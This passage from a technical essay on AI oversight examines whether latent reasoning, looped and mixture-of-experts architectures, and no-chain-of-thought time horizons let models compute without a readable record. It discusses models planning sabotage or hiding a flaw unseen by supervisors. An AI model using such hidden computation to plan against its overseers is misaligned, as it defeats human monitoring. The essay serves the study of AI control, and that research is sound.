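Looping adds computation to each token, whereas Coconut lets a model run several passes in a row without choosing any words. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut in 2024, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by gradually replacing its written reasoning steps with vectors. It solved 34% of the maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 43% for the same model with written reasoning. On a logic task that required searching through a network of statements, it scored 97%, compared with 78% with written reasoning. GPT-2 is too small to show which method would work better in a modern system.

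Developers can also make a model pass a hidden state from one token to the next, even if they trained it without this ability. Geiping and colleagues' model normally starts its loops for each token from a random vector. When the team started from the previous token's final vector instead, without retraining the model, it settled on its predictions one or two loops sooner. With this change, a model with limited depth per token can run a hidden chain of computation through the whole response.

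Saving memory creates a similar route. Ouro normally stores separate attention data for each of its four loops. The team tried keeping only the fourth loop's data while the model wrote its answer, which cut the cache to a quarter of its size. The smaller model's score on GSM8K hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.85%, and its score on the competition maths problems fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. When the model kept only the first loop's data, its GSM8K score fell to 19%.

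A cache a quarter of the size is worth a lot to a company that serves many users. With the smaller cache, though, the first loop for each new token can read what the fourth loop produced for earlier tokens, which permits the long hidden chain described in the last section. A developer could make this change after training, purely to save money, and leave the number of loops unchanged. But Raschka notes that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between their model's two passes and rejected the idea because the model got worse.

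### Does hidden depth replace written reasoning?

If deeper models wrote less, each gain in depth would leave people less reasoning to read. The full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds each token's final vector into the next pass, provides the most direct test of this. Raschka reports that with this feedback, a base model with one billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems, while its accuracy stayed the same or improved. The difference in length disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses.

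Instruction tuning may teach a model to write at the length of its examples, whether or not it needs to. The tuned model could be producing working that looks complete but that it could partly do without. Length is therefore poor evidence that tuning undid the replacement, and altering the written steps would be a better test. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a conventionally larger model, which matters because stronger models often need fewer words anyway. Raschka gives the example of GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance.

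In other experiments, looping helped models that also wrote out their reasoning. The Ouro reasoning models were trained on 8.3 million examples, many with long written solutions, and performed best when they used both text and loops. The small models that solved synthetic word problems also wrote out each operation, and looping still raised their accuracy by 16 points. The extra depth evidently helped them choose or carry out the written steps correctly.

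So in the models tested so far, hidden depth adds to written reasoning and may also replace some of it. None of the studies above uses the fairer test proposed earlier, which gives shallow and deep models the same total computation and lets both write freely. To settle the question, that test would also have to reward correct answers to hard problems and measure how much each model depends on the text it writes.

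### Can people read the latent states?

Ouro's hidden computation is easier to inspect than that of most models. Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop, not just the last, so researchers can use its normal output stage to turn the vector after each loop into words. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that this gives a more faithful record of the model's reasoning than a chain of thought, which may only be a justification for an answer the model has already chosen.

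They tested this by asking models whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. In Qwen3 4B, an ordinary reasoning model, a simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's internal state before the model wrote any reasoning. In Ouro, the state at the end of one loop didn't reliably predict the answer after the next. The second and fourth loops gave the same answer for only 361 of 1,000 pairs.

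This is good evidence that the later loops contribute to the final answer, but much weaker evidence that people can follow the computation. There were only two possible answers, so 36% agreement means that the second loop's answer was usually the opposite of the final one. A supervisor who relied on it to predict the final answer would do worse than by guessing at random. Even when the output stage shows that the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no", it does not show why.

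Other readings of hidden states are also partial. Geiping and colleagues tracked how quickly each token's vector settled over successive loops. In a question about harming someone, the vectors at the key words took longest to settle. The model also took about 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high school maths. These measurements show where a model needs more loops, which might help a supervisor decide what to examine, but they don't reveal the content of its reasoning.

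The SMELT team found that on the second run through the same layers, the model mostly attended to the same places in the text. Of the eight tokens to which each attention head gave most weight, 56% to 66% were the same on both runs, about twice the overlap between two unrelated heads. In one bracket-matching task, the most important head gave only 24% of its attention to the worked examples in the prompt on the first run, but 85% on the second. In these results, the second run seems to refine the first instead of starting a separate line of thought. This is mildly reassuring about loops that run only twice, but it is weak evidence about models that run 32 loops or pass vectors along for thousands of tokens.

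Training explains much of the difference in readability. Ouro's states have to produce sensible words after every loop, and DiffusionGemma's vectors are blends of known tokens, so both stay close to human vocabulary. Nothing keeps a vector close to that vocabulary if it only has to be useful to the next pass. Even with Ouro, the team observed how predictions changed but did not alter the hidden reasoning, because they couldn't edit a latent state the way one can change a number in a written solution. Without testing such edits, a plausible reading of a vector may describe something the model never used.

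## What sparse activation does and does not limit

A mixture of experts gives a model more parameters without more arithmetic per token, whereas looping adds depth with the same number of parameters. Developers already use mixtures of experts on a large scale, mainly to save money. The design limits how much a model calculates for each token, but hidden planning may depend more on how many operations the model can do in a row.

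### How a router picks experts

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router selects which experts, or alternative feed-forward parts, process a token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, set out the usual procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one score sᵢ for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

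gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts.

All other experts get a weight of zero and are not run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x). If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The next layer has its own router, which selects from that layer's own experts.

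Without a correction during training, a router may send nearly every token to the same few experts, and the others then learn very little. Developers therefore add a term to the training loss that penalizes an uneven spread.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example model has 28 layers and uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer. It stores 1,792 experts of about 51 million parameters each, but a token passes through only 224 of them. With 256 experts per layer, the experts' total size would rise from 91 billion parameters to about 365 billion, but a token would still use 224 experts. Only the router would do more computation, because its matrix would grow from about 131,000 numbers per layer to 524,000. That is still tiny compared with the 408 million parameters in the eight chosen experts.

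The cap applies to one token at a time. The next token may go through different experts, and a long response could use all of them. The computer still has to store every expert, so the design saves arithmetic but not memory.

### Why sparse models are cheaper to train

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, measured what developers gain from this. They define sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle, which is 87.5% in the example above, and they trained models at levels from 0% to 98%. Training takes roughly

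C = 6 × Nₐ × D

arithmetic operations, where Nₐ is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget C, a model with half as many active parameters can therefore train on twice as much text.

At every budget tested, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in new training runs.

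The advantage depends on having room for the extra parameters. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total, more sparsity helped only up to a point, and models with up to about 500 million parameters usually did best with no sparsity at all. For a given total, the best model was denser when the training budget was larger. (The paper's summary states the opposite, but its detailed results support this direction.) They counted only arithmetic, not memory use or the movement of data between processors. A shortage of fresh text could also reduce the advantage, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data.

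Despite these drawbacks, Nakamura and colleagues describe the design as a de facto standard and name Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. Developers will evidently accept a limit on each step if it makes training cheaper. This is weak evidence about whether they would accept a limit on depth, which the looping experiments suggest would make training more expensive.

### Facts and reasoning

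A sparse model might perform well with little compute because it stores many facts, reasons well, or both. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that extra experts mainly help with storing facts.

Part of their case is a proof about one-layer transformers that must determine whether a path of exactly two links joins two given points in a network. Attention gathers information about the links into a single vector, which the chosen expert then processes. If the vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, no expert can recover what is missing, so adding experts doesn't help. The required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points, and a dense model with one vector entry per point can do the task.

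Memorising works differently because each expert can store part of the material. Suppose a model must learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs. A dense transformer needs about n parameters and uses all of them for every input. With K experts and vectors of width m, a sparse model needs only about n/K + K × m active parameters. For a million inputs, 100 experts and a width of 100, that is 20,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

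Jelassi and colleagues found the same difference in trained models. When they trained small models to memorise phone books of invented names and numbers, the largest book a model could learn depended on its total parameters. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense one with ten times as many. Extra width helped models find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, but extra experts barely helped. All these models had 12 layers, so the results concern width and the amount of arithmetic, not depth.

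They then trained 20-layer language models on about 65 billion tokens. Sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters answered factual questions about equally well, but the sparse ones did worse on maths and common sense. This comparison favours the dense models because they do much more arithmetic for each token. Among models that predicted text equally well, the sparse ones knew more facts and reasoned roughly as well as the dense ones.

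Nakamura and colleagues found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active. Adding experts always lowered the training loss and improved answers to trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, performance improved at first and then declined. The pattern was similar for models that write code, with denser designs performing better once the number of active parameters was large.

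One likely reason is that each expert trains on too little text. On average, an expert trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens when 2 of 8 experts are active, but only about 1 billion when 2 of 256 are active. Maths scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting idle parameters, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more text, the best design might be sparser.

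*Mixture of Parrots* therefore does not show that experts generally fail to improve reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, from Meta, compared sparse and dense models at equal training compute and found that sparsity improved both overall scores and reasoning. At 5 × 10²⁰ operations, models with 0.3 billion active parameters, and at least eight experts stored for each one in use, beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on both. By the formula above, that much compute trains the sparse models on about 280 billion tokens and the dense one on about 83 billion. Sparsity seems to help reasoning as long as the computation it saves is used to train on enough extra text.

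### Can writing make up for less arithmetic?

A model that does less arithmetic per token might make up for this by writing more tokens. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with models from the Qwen1.5 family. They showed each model ten worked examples and rewrote the solutions at lengths from about 5 to 100 words, because models tend to write answers about as long as the examples they see. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length. It rose from 20% to 70% for the dense model with 14 billion parameters, but only from 1% to 5% for the dense model with 0.5 billion.

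The one sparse model in the test gained more from each extra word than the researchers would expect from a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This fits the hope that written steps can compensate for weaker passes, but one sparse model isn't enough to establish it. The model also stored more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic, so it may have gained more because it was a better model overall.

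Nakamura and colleagues found less encouraging results. They took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at every problem and, separately, trained the models on maths problems with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores, but the sparsest models still did worse than somewhat denser ones. However, making 128 separate attempts adds parallel work without lengthening the chain of reasoning.

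### Does sparsity make a model shallower?

None of this limits depth directly, yet Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations without readable output, than dense models. Their automatic calculator gives 4,096 for the example model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses about as many parameters per token. But the two models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with experts. Applying the approximate formula from Redwood Research to both shows how much this matters:

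| | Mixture-of-experts example | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Width of the vectors | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Length of text in tokens | 512 | 131,072 |
| Calculator's bound | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Redwood's formula | 28 × (4 × 11 + 9 + 17) = 1,960 | 48 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 3,936 |

The formula has no term for experts, but it still gives Gemma twice the depth of the sparse model, mostly because Gemma has more layers. If Gemma had 28 layers and kept its width and text length, the formula would give 28 × 82 = 2,296, not far above the sparse model's 1,960.

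Text length affects depth even less than the formula suggests, because most of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited stretch of text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that shortening the text from 131,072 tokens to 512 lowers Gemma's depth only from 8,754 to 8,626.

The calculator still gives a larger gap than the formula, with about 235 operations per layer for Gemma and 146 for the sparse model. Normalisation probably explains much of the remaining difference. Gemma 3 normalises its vectors before and after each part of a layer, and normalisation makes up nearly half the depth of a typical layer in the hand calculation for its smallest version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the sparse model only as a "vanilla" design.

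A sparse layer is about as deep as a dense layer with the same total number of parameters, even though it does an eighth of the feed-forward arithmetic. The feed-forward part of that dense layer would consist of all 64 experts side by side. A circuit can run them all at the same time and calculate the router's scores while they run, after which the router only has to set 56 of the 64 weights to zero. Compared with a dense layer with the same number of active parameters, a sparse layer is slightly deeper, if anything, because choosing and combining the experts takes a few extra operations.

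Sparsity may still lead developers to build shallower models. The trend that Redwood Research found in open models implies that a dense model with 91 billion parameters would be about 1.7 times as deep as a sparse one with 11 billion active parameters. Developers who can increase a model's knowledge by adding experts have less reason to add layers. But the trend only describes past choices, and the architecture would still allow developers to build a sparse model with 100 layers.

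### Sparse models with variable or extra depth

Other designs vary computation from token to token. In Mixture-of-Depths, a router selects which tokens go through a layer, and the others skip it. Like Mixture-of-Recursions, this lowers the average computation but not the maximum depth. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth that a system uses in practice the most important figure to track, and treats the distribution of depths as additional information.

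Sparsity can also make extra depth more attractive. In a dense looped model, a token goes through the same weights on every pass. In a sparse one, the router can send it to different experts on the second pass, so the extra depth also gives it access to new parameters. The Meta team expresses the benefit of looping as an equivalent number of active parameters:

N_eff = Nₐ + κ₁ · N_loop · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂)).

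Here R is the number of passes and N_loop is the number of parameters in the looped block. The benefit cannot exceed κ₁ · N_loop, and κ₂ determines how many passes it takes to get close to that limit. Both constants are larger in sparser models, so looping helps these models more and keeps helping over more passes. The team fitted the law to models with up to eight passes, and the law also predicted the loss well at 16 passes.

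More memory, by contrast, favours experts over loops. For a training budget of 5 × 10²¹ operations, the law predicts that the best model with 3 GB for its weights runs its looped block twice, while the best model with 10 GB has more experts and no loop. A company with plenty of memory might therefore add experts instead of loops. The law's prediction comes from models with at most 1 billion active parameters, far smaller than the systems that safety researchers worry about.

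Experts and loops also improve different abilities. The Meta team compared a looped sparse model with 1.3 billion parameters to an ordinary sparse model with 2.9 billion, using about equal training compute. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5% on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and the larger model scored 42.9%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the looped model scored 27.1% and the larger model 39.8%. Developers who want both abilities have a reason to combine experts and loops, as SMELT does.

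### Are sparse models easier to understand?

Sparse activation could help supervisors, even without reducing depth, if it made each step easier to interpret. A router's choices are easy to record, and in the 28-layer example the record for each token lists 224 experts. If each expert handled a recognisable subject, this list would show what kind of knowledge the model was drawing on.

The phone-book results suggest that different experts store different facts, but not that the facts are grouped by subject. Training rewards an even spread of tokens across experts, whether or not the subjects in the text divide evenly. In each layer, the router can choose 8 of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways, and each expert is a dense network with 51 million parameters. The list of chosen experts shows where a computation took place, but someone still has to work out what those experts did.

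OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies sparsity to individual weights rather than whole experts. The researchers forced most weights to zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining parts, called the circuit for that task, were on average about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance fell severely, which shows that the model had been relying on it.

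*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers had an explanation that passed the team's checks, far more than in dense models. The evidence comes from small networks, including a dense comparison model with 70 million parameters.

Weight sparsity slightly shortens the chain of operations. Adding 16 inputs in pairs takes four rounds, compared with 11 for 2,048 inputs, although the number of layers stays the same. But weight sparsity is inefficient, because processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. A mixture of experts skips whole blocks, so it saves money where weight sparsity generally doesn't. *Individual Parameters* describes weight-sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability".

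The OpenAI researchers use weight sparsity without giving up an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it. Linear maps called bridges convert each model's internal state into the other's. The training aims for good predictions even when a computation switches between sparse and dense layers partway through. A supervisor could then study a sparse layer to learn what the corresponding dense layer does, if the two reach their results in the same way.

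## Tests of released models that must answer without written reasoning

The number of layers, experts or loops in a model limits how much it can compute in one step. To find out what released models achieve within those limits, researchers make them answer questions immediately, with no written working. They usually report the result as a time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it.

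### Turning accuracy into minutes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed time horizons for agents that can reason in text and use tools. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the first step is to estimate how long each task takes a human expert. METR mostly does this by paying professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

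p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p(t) is one half. A no-CoT time horizon is the same quantity for a model that must answer without a chain of thought.

A model can succeed on some tasks longer than its horizon. With a horizon of three minutes and β = 1 (chosen for illustration), it would answer 20% of twelve-minute questions and 9% of thirty-minute ones. Success also varies a lot between tasks of the same length. METR put GPT-5's horizon for agent work at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a short no-CoT horizon may therefore still be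 able to do a particular long task reliably without written reasoning, which would matter a great deal to a supervisor if that task were planning sabotage.

The time a person needs for a task is also a loose measure of the serial reasoning it requires. A person may spend one minute reading a question, another recalling facts and a third combining them. A transformer reads the whole question in parallel and recalls many facts at once, so perhaps only combining the facts requires a chain of dependent steps.

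### Three minutes, doubling every year

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest study of this kind, with over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The no-CoT time horizon of the best models doubled about once a year for six years, and GPT-5.5 reached more than 3 minutes. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase, so the trend implies a horizon of about 3 seconds at the start of that period.

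Gould and colleagues also measured task length in tokens of written reasoning instead of human minutes. This reasoning-token horizon is above 1,500 tokens, or about two pages of text. At that length, a model can skip working that a supervisor could have read and still answer correctly about half the time. It has not necessarily carried out 1,500 steps in a row, because much of any written solution consists of connecting words, restatements and checks.

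A three-minute horizon matters for the argument about weak steps because Fabien Roger compared a plan against humanity to a complex human deception that takes minutes to work out. The best models now have horizons in that range, but these were measured on benchmark questions, which have short answers and usually a known method. Without written reasoning, inventing a plan and checking it against what other people will do may be much harder than answering such questions.

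The study's median projections are above 7 minutes by 2028 and above 25 minutes by 2030. Going from 7 to 25 minutes in two years requires a doubling about every 13 months, so the projections mostly extend the past trend. The 2030 figure is sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from 7 minutes in 2028, it would be 44 minutes if the doubling time were 9 months and 18 minutes if it were 18 months.

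Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These were software tasks for agents, and the same flat stretch may not exist for questions answered without written reasoning. If it does, models could move from 3 minutes to 25 well before 2030, but this would be a smaller improvement than it appears.

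### Maths problems and chains of facts

Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to easy competition maths problems. Without chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. The human times are the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt had no measurements of people solving these problems, so he asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, to estimate how long a typical participant in a US high school competition would take. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the horizon would change but the doubling time would not.

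In a related experiment, Greenblatt added meaningless text, a count from 1 up to some number, between the problem and the answer. The prompt told the model that these filler tokens would give it extra space to process the problem. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

Filler lets a transformer compute more in parallel but adds no depth, and it did not help He and colleagues' small models on long lists of permutations. So if the extra positions caused the gain on maths problems, those problems contain work that the model can do in parallel.

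The prompt might also have raised accuracy by itself. Models are sensitive to wording, and telling a model that it has extra space to process a problem may suggest that the questioner expects a careful, correct answer. A control could keep the same filler but describe it as a distraction that gives the model time to forget the problem. If accuracy still rose, extra computation would be a more convincing explanation.

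In January 2026 Greenblatt tested how many facts a model can link without writing out its reasoning. For example, a question might ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, which is radon. Such questions come closer to measuring serial reasoning than most maths problems do, because each fact is easy to look up and the difficulty lies in linking them.

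GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered about 10% of the two-step questions and 4% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, correctly answered 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Filler and repetition helped the strongest models here too, which is a little surprising because the questions are designed so that each step depends on the one before. Perhaps the extra positions let a model try several candidates for the first fact at once, or look up the same fact in more than one way.

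A network with dozens of layers could in principle chain together far more than three lookups, so today's models seem to leave most of their serial capacity unused on these questions. This weakens the case for relying on a depth limit, because training still has a lot of room to improve what models do within their existing layers.

### The gap between silent answers and agent work

A model that can write its reasoning and use tools has a far longer horizon than one that has to answer at once. The available figures come from different models and tasks:

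| Model | Tasks and conditions | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths, no written reasoning | About 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Questions from 43 benchmarks, no written reasoning | Over 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software tasks as an agent | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software tasks as an agent | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Software and research tasks as an agent | About a work week |

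The figure for Opus 4.5 as an agent comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Cotra (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and doesn't take the central number literally. METR's tasks had become too easy for the newest models, and by May 2026 METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR addressed this problem with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

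Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table with both kinds of measurement. Its horizon as an agent is about 83 times its horizon on maths without written working. This ratio reflects differences in subject and tools as well as the ability to write. One set consists of short maths problems, and the other of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all kinds of economically valuable work, so the choice of subject could account for part of the ratio. The agent could also run code and read error messages, which a model answering a maths problem could not.

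Human times add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, that error alone could move the ratio from 83 to anywhere between 36 and 190. Counting failed human attempts would raise the agent horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the project than someone who works on it every day. The ratio is therefore good evidence that released models get much further with text and tools than without, but it can't reliably distinguish a factor of 30 from a factor of 300.

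Growth rates are easier to compare, since a constant error in human times doesn't affect them. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold per year, while the no-CoT horizon only doubles. On these figures, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year, and models do a growing share of their longest work through text and tools that people can inspect.

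This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who favours weak steps. Capability has grown mostly in the part of the system that produces a record, and commercial competition caused this without any rule requiring it. But the part that leaves no record has also become more capable. Whether an unseen step is dangerous depends on what it can accomplish, and a model whose agent horizon rises from a day to a year can still plan for three minutes unseen.

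A cleaner measurement would give one model the same questions with and without written reasoning, and use the same human times for both, so that any difference came from the writing. It still would not cover tasks too long for any model to attempt without written reasoning, which probably account for most of the benefit of writing.

### Ability rose faster than depth

Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has barely grown in recent years. If the no-CoT horizon rose 64-fold in six years over roughly the same period, greater depth cannot be the main reason. Even if depth had doubled every three years, the fast end of Redwood's forecast for ordinary transformers, models would only have become four times as deep. A limit on depth caps the longest chain of operations in a single step, but the step can still become more capable because developers keep finding better uses for the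 operations within that cap.

However, the depth figures describe open models, while the strongest no-CoT results come from closed models whose layer counts are secret. A modest difference in depth can matter a great deal on some tasks. On the permutation problem, trained transformers needed 4.8 extra layers per doubling, so 29 extra layers would be enough for a 64-fold increase. Few benchmark questions have steps that combine as neatly as permutations do, so depth probably doesn't fully explain the no-CoT results. Still, testing open models with known layer counts would be more informative than comparing models across companies.

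Something other than depth must explain most of the rise, and the candidates have different consequences for a supervisor.

The least worrying explanation would be memorised shortcuts. Benchmark questions and their solutions circulate on the internet, and a model that has seen a problem, or a similar one, can answer without working it out. Shortcuts probably account for some of the increase on 43 public benchmarks. They explain the fact-chaining results less well, because few texts link Tesla's age at death to the periodic table, and three-step combinations are rarer still. They also don't explain why filler would help, since a stored answer should need no extra computation. A planner facing a new situation would gain little from memorised answers, though it might gain from memorised tactics.

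More parameters could help by adding knowledge, since a model can't combine two facts unless it knows both. The experiments on sparse models found that extra parameters mostly add knowledge. Wider vectors also let a pass keep more partial results at once. But if models gained facts without gaining depth, they should improve most on recall, and less on questions built from facts that all the models already know. Greenblatt tried to build his chains from such facts, so the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that models also became better at combining facts.

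Better parallel methods would explain that, and also the effect of filler. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from filler, and earlier models apparently could not use the extra positions. A model might learn to try several values of an unknown at the same time, or to work forward from the givens and backward from the goal simultaneously. Either method would let it do more with the same number of layers. Of the explanations considered here, this one weakens a depth limit most, because a better method may also work on problems that were not in the model's training data.

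### What pretraining loss adds

Better pretraining could explain several of these changes, and the pretraining loss measures it directly. A standard transformer predicts each token in a single forward pass, so its loss on unfamiliar text tests what it can do without written reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of these results (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is measured in natural logarithms, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17% a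 year.

The slow period is a problem for the idea that pretraining explains everything. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A no-CoT horizon that doubles every year would have grown about eightfold in that time. The measurement may explain part of the contradiction. GPT-4o introduced a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, which are harder to predict one at a time, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the flat loss could hide real progress. The no-CoT trend also covers more than one company and more than code.

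Still, the later stages of training probably contributed too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning and appears when o3 writes out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning may also have taught models to do some of the practised steps without writing them out. Testing pairs like this one with written reasoning switched off would show how large that effect is.

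The fast period matters more for the future. *Think Fast* appeared in June 2026, before GPT-6 and its successors, and its projections extend a trend that formed mostly while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. If no-CoT ability follows loss even loosely, the projection of 7 minutes by 2028 could be too low.

The steep drop in loss may not continue. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research and several delayed increases in computing power within a few months. This account fits the public timeline, and it would make the drop a one-time catch-up. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. The lower loss could also come from greater depth instead of better training, since looping lowers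 loss too. The recent drop therefore doesn't clearly show progress at fixed depth, particularly for GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is shorter than that of earlier models.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this in a research note of December 5, which it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. A new model could then be much better at a single prediction without gaining as much from a long chain of them. Between GPT-4o and o3, the whole system improved while single predictions stayed about the same. In 2026 the opposite may have happened, which would shift capability back towards the computation inside each prediction,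 which nobody can read.

### Holding a step's ability constant

Suppose a developer wanted to keep the no-CoT horizon at its present level by removing layers. If the horizon were proportional to depth, as it roughly is on tasks whose stages don't merge, the developer would have to halve the number of layers every year to offset a yearly doubling of the horizon. A 96-layer model would have six layers after four years. In the SMELT experiments, removing a quarter of a small model's layers was already a substantial disadvantage, so no company would follow such a schedule for long.

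A fixed cap on depth is more realistic, and it would still rule out sudden increases from many loops or from vectors passed between tokens. But it would need regular tests of what models can do beneath it, which is why Redwood Research treats depth as a complement to measuring ability without written reasoning. The tests would also have to include the tasks that supervisors fear, such as choosing where to hide a flaw in a program, because a three-minute average over exam questions gives little idea of how long a model could plan such a task unseen.

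## Whether weak steps limit what an agent does

A limit on each forward pass doesn't restrict how many passes a system runs or what people let it do with the output. An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the latest result, such as an error message or a web page, writes some reasoning, and then writes a command. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats. Papers on agents often call each action a step, but one action can take thousands of forward passes.

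Suppose a company uses an agent to fix a fault on its website. How far the agent gets depends partly on how well the model reasons, but also on how many actions the company pays for, which tools the agent can use, whether it can keep notes when the text grows too long for the model, and whether it can change the live site or only a copy. A small model with the password to the live site can take the site offline, which a much more capable model without the password could do only after breaking in.

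Weak steps limit an agent indirectly. A model that computes less before each token will probably make more mistakes, and mistakes add up over a long task.

### Small errors over many actions

If a model gets 0.1% of its actions wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 actions all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of actions it can complete without error half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, which is 69 actions at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues, an improvement that looks small on single actions can therefore make much longer tasks possible. In practice the errors aren't independent. In tests of household tasks, online shopping and research questions, agents made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes.

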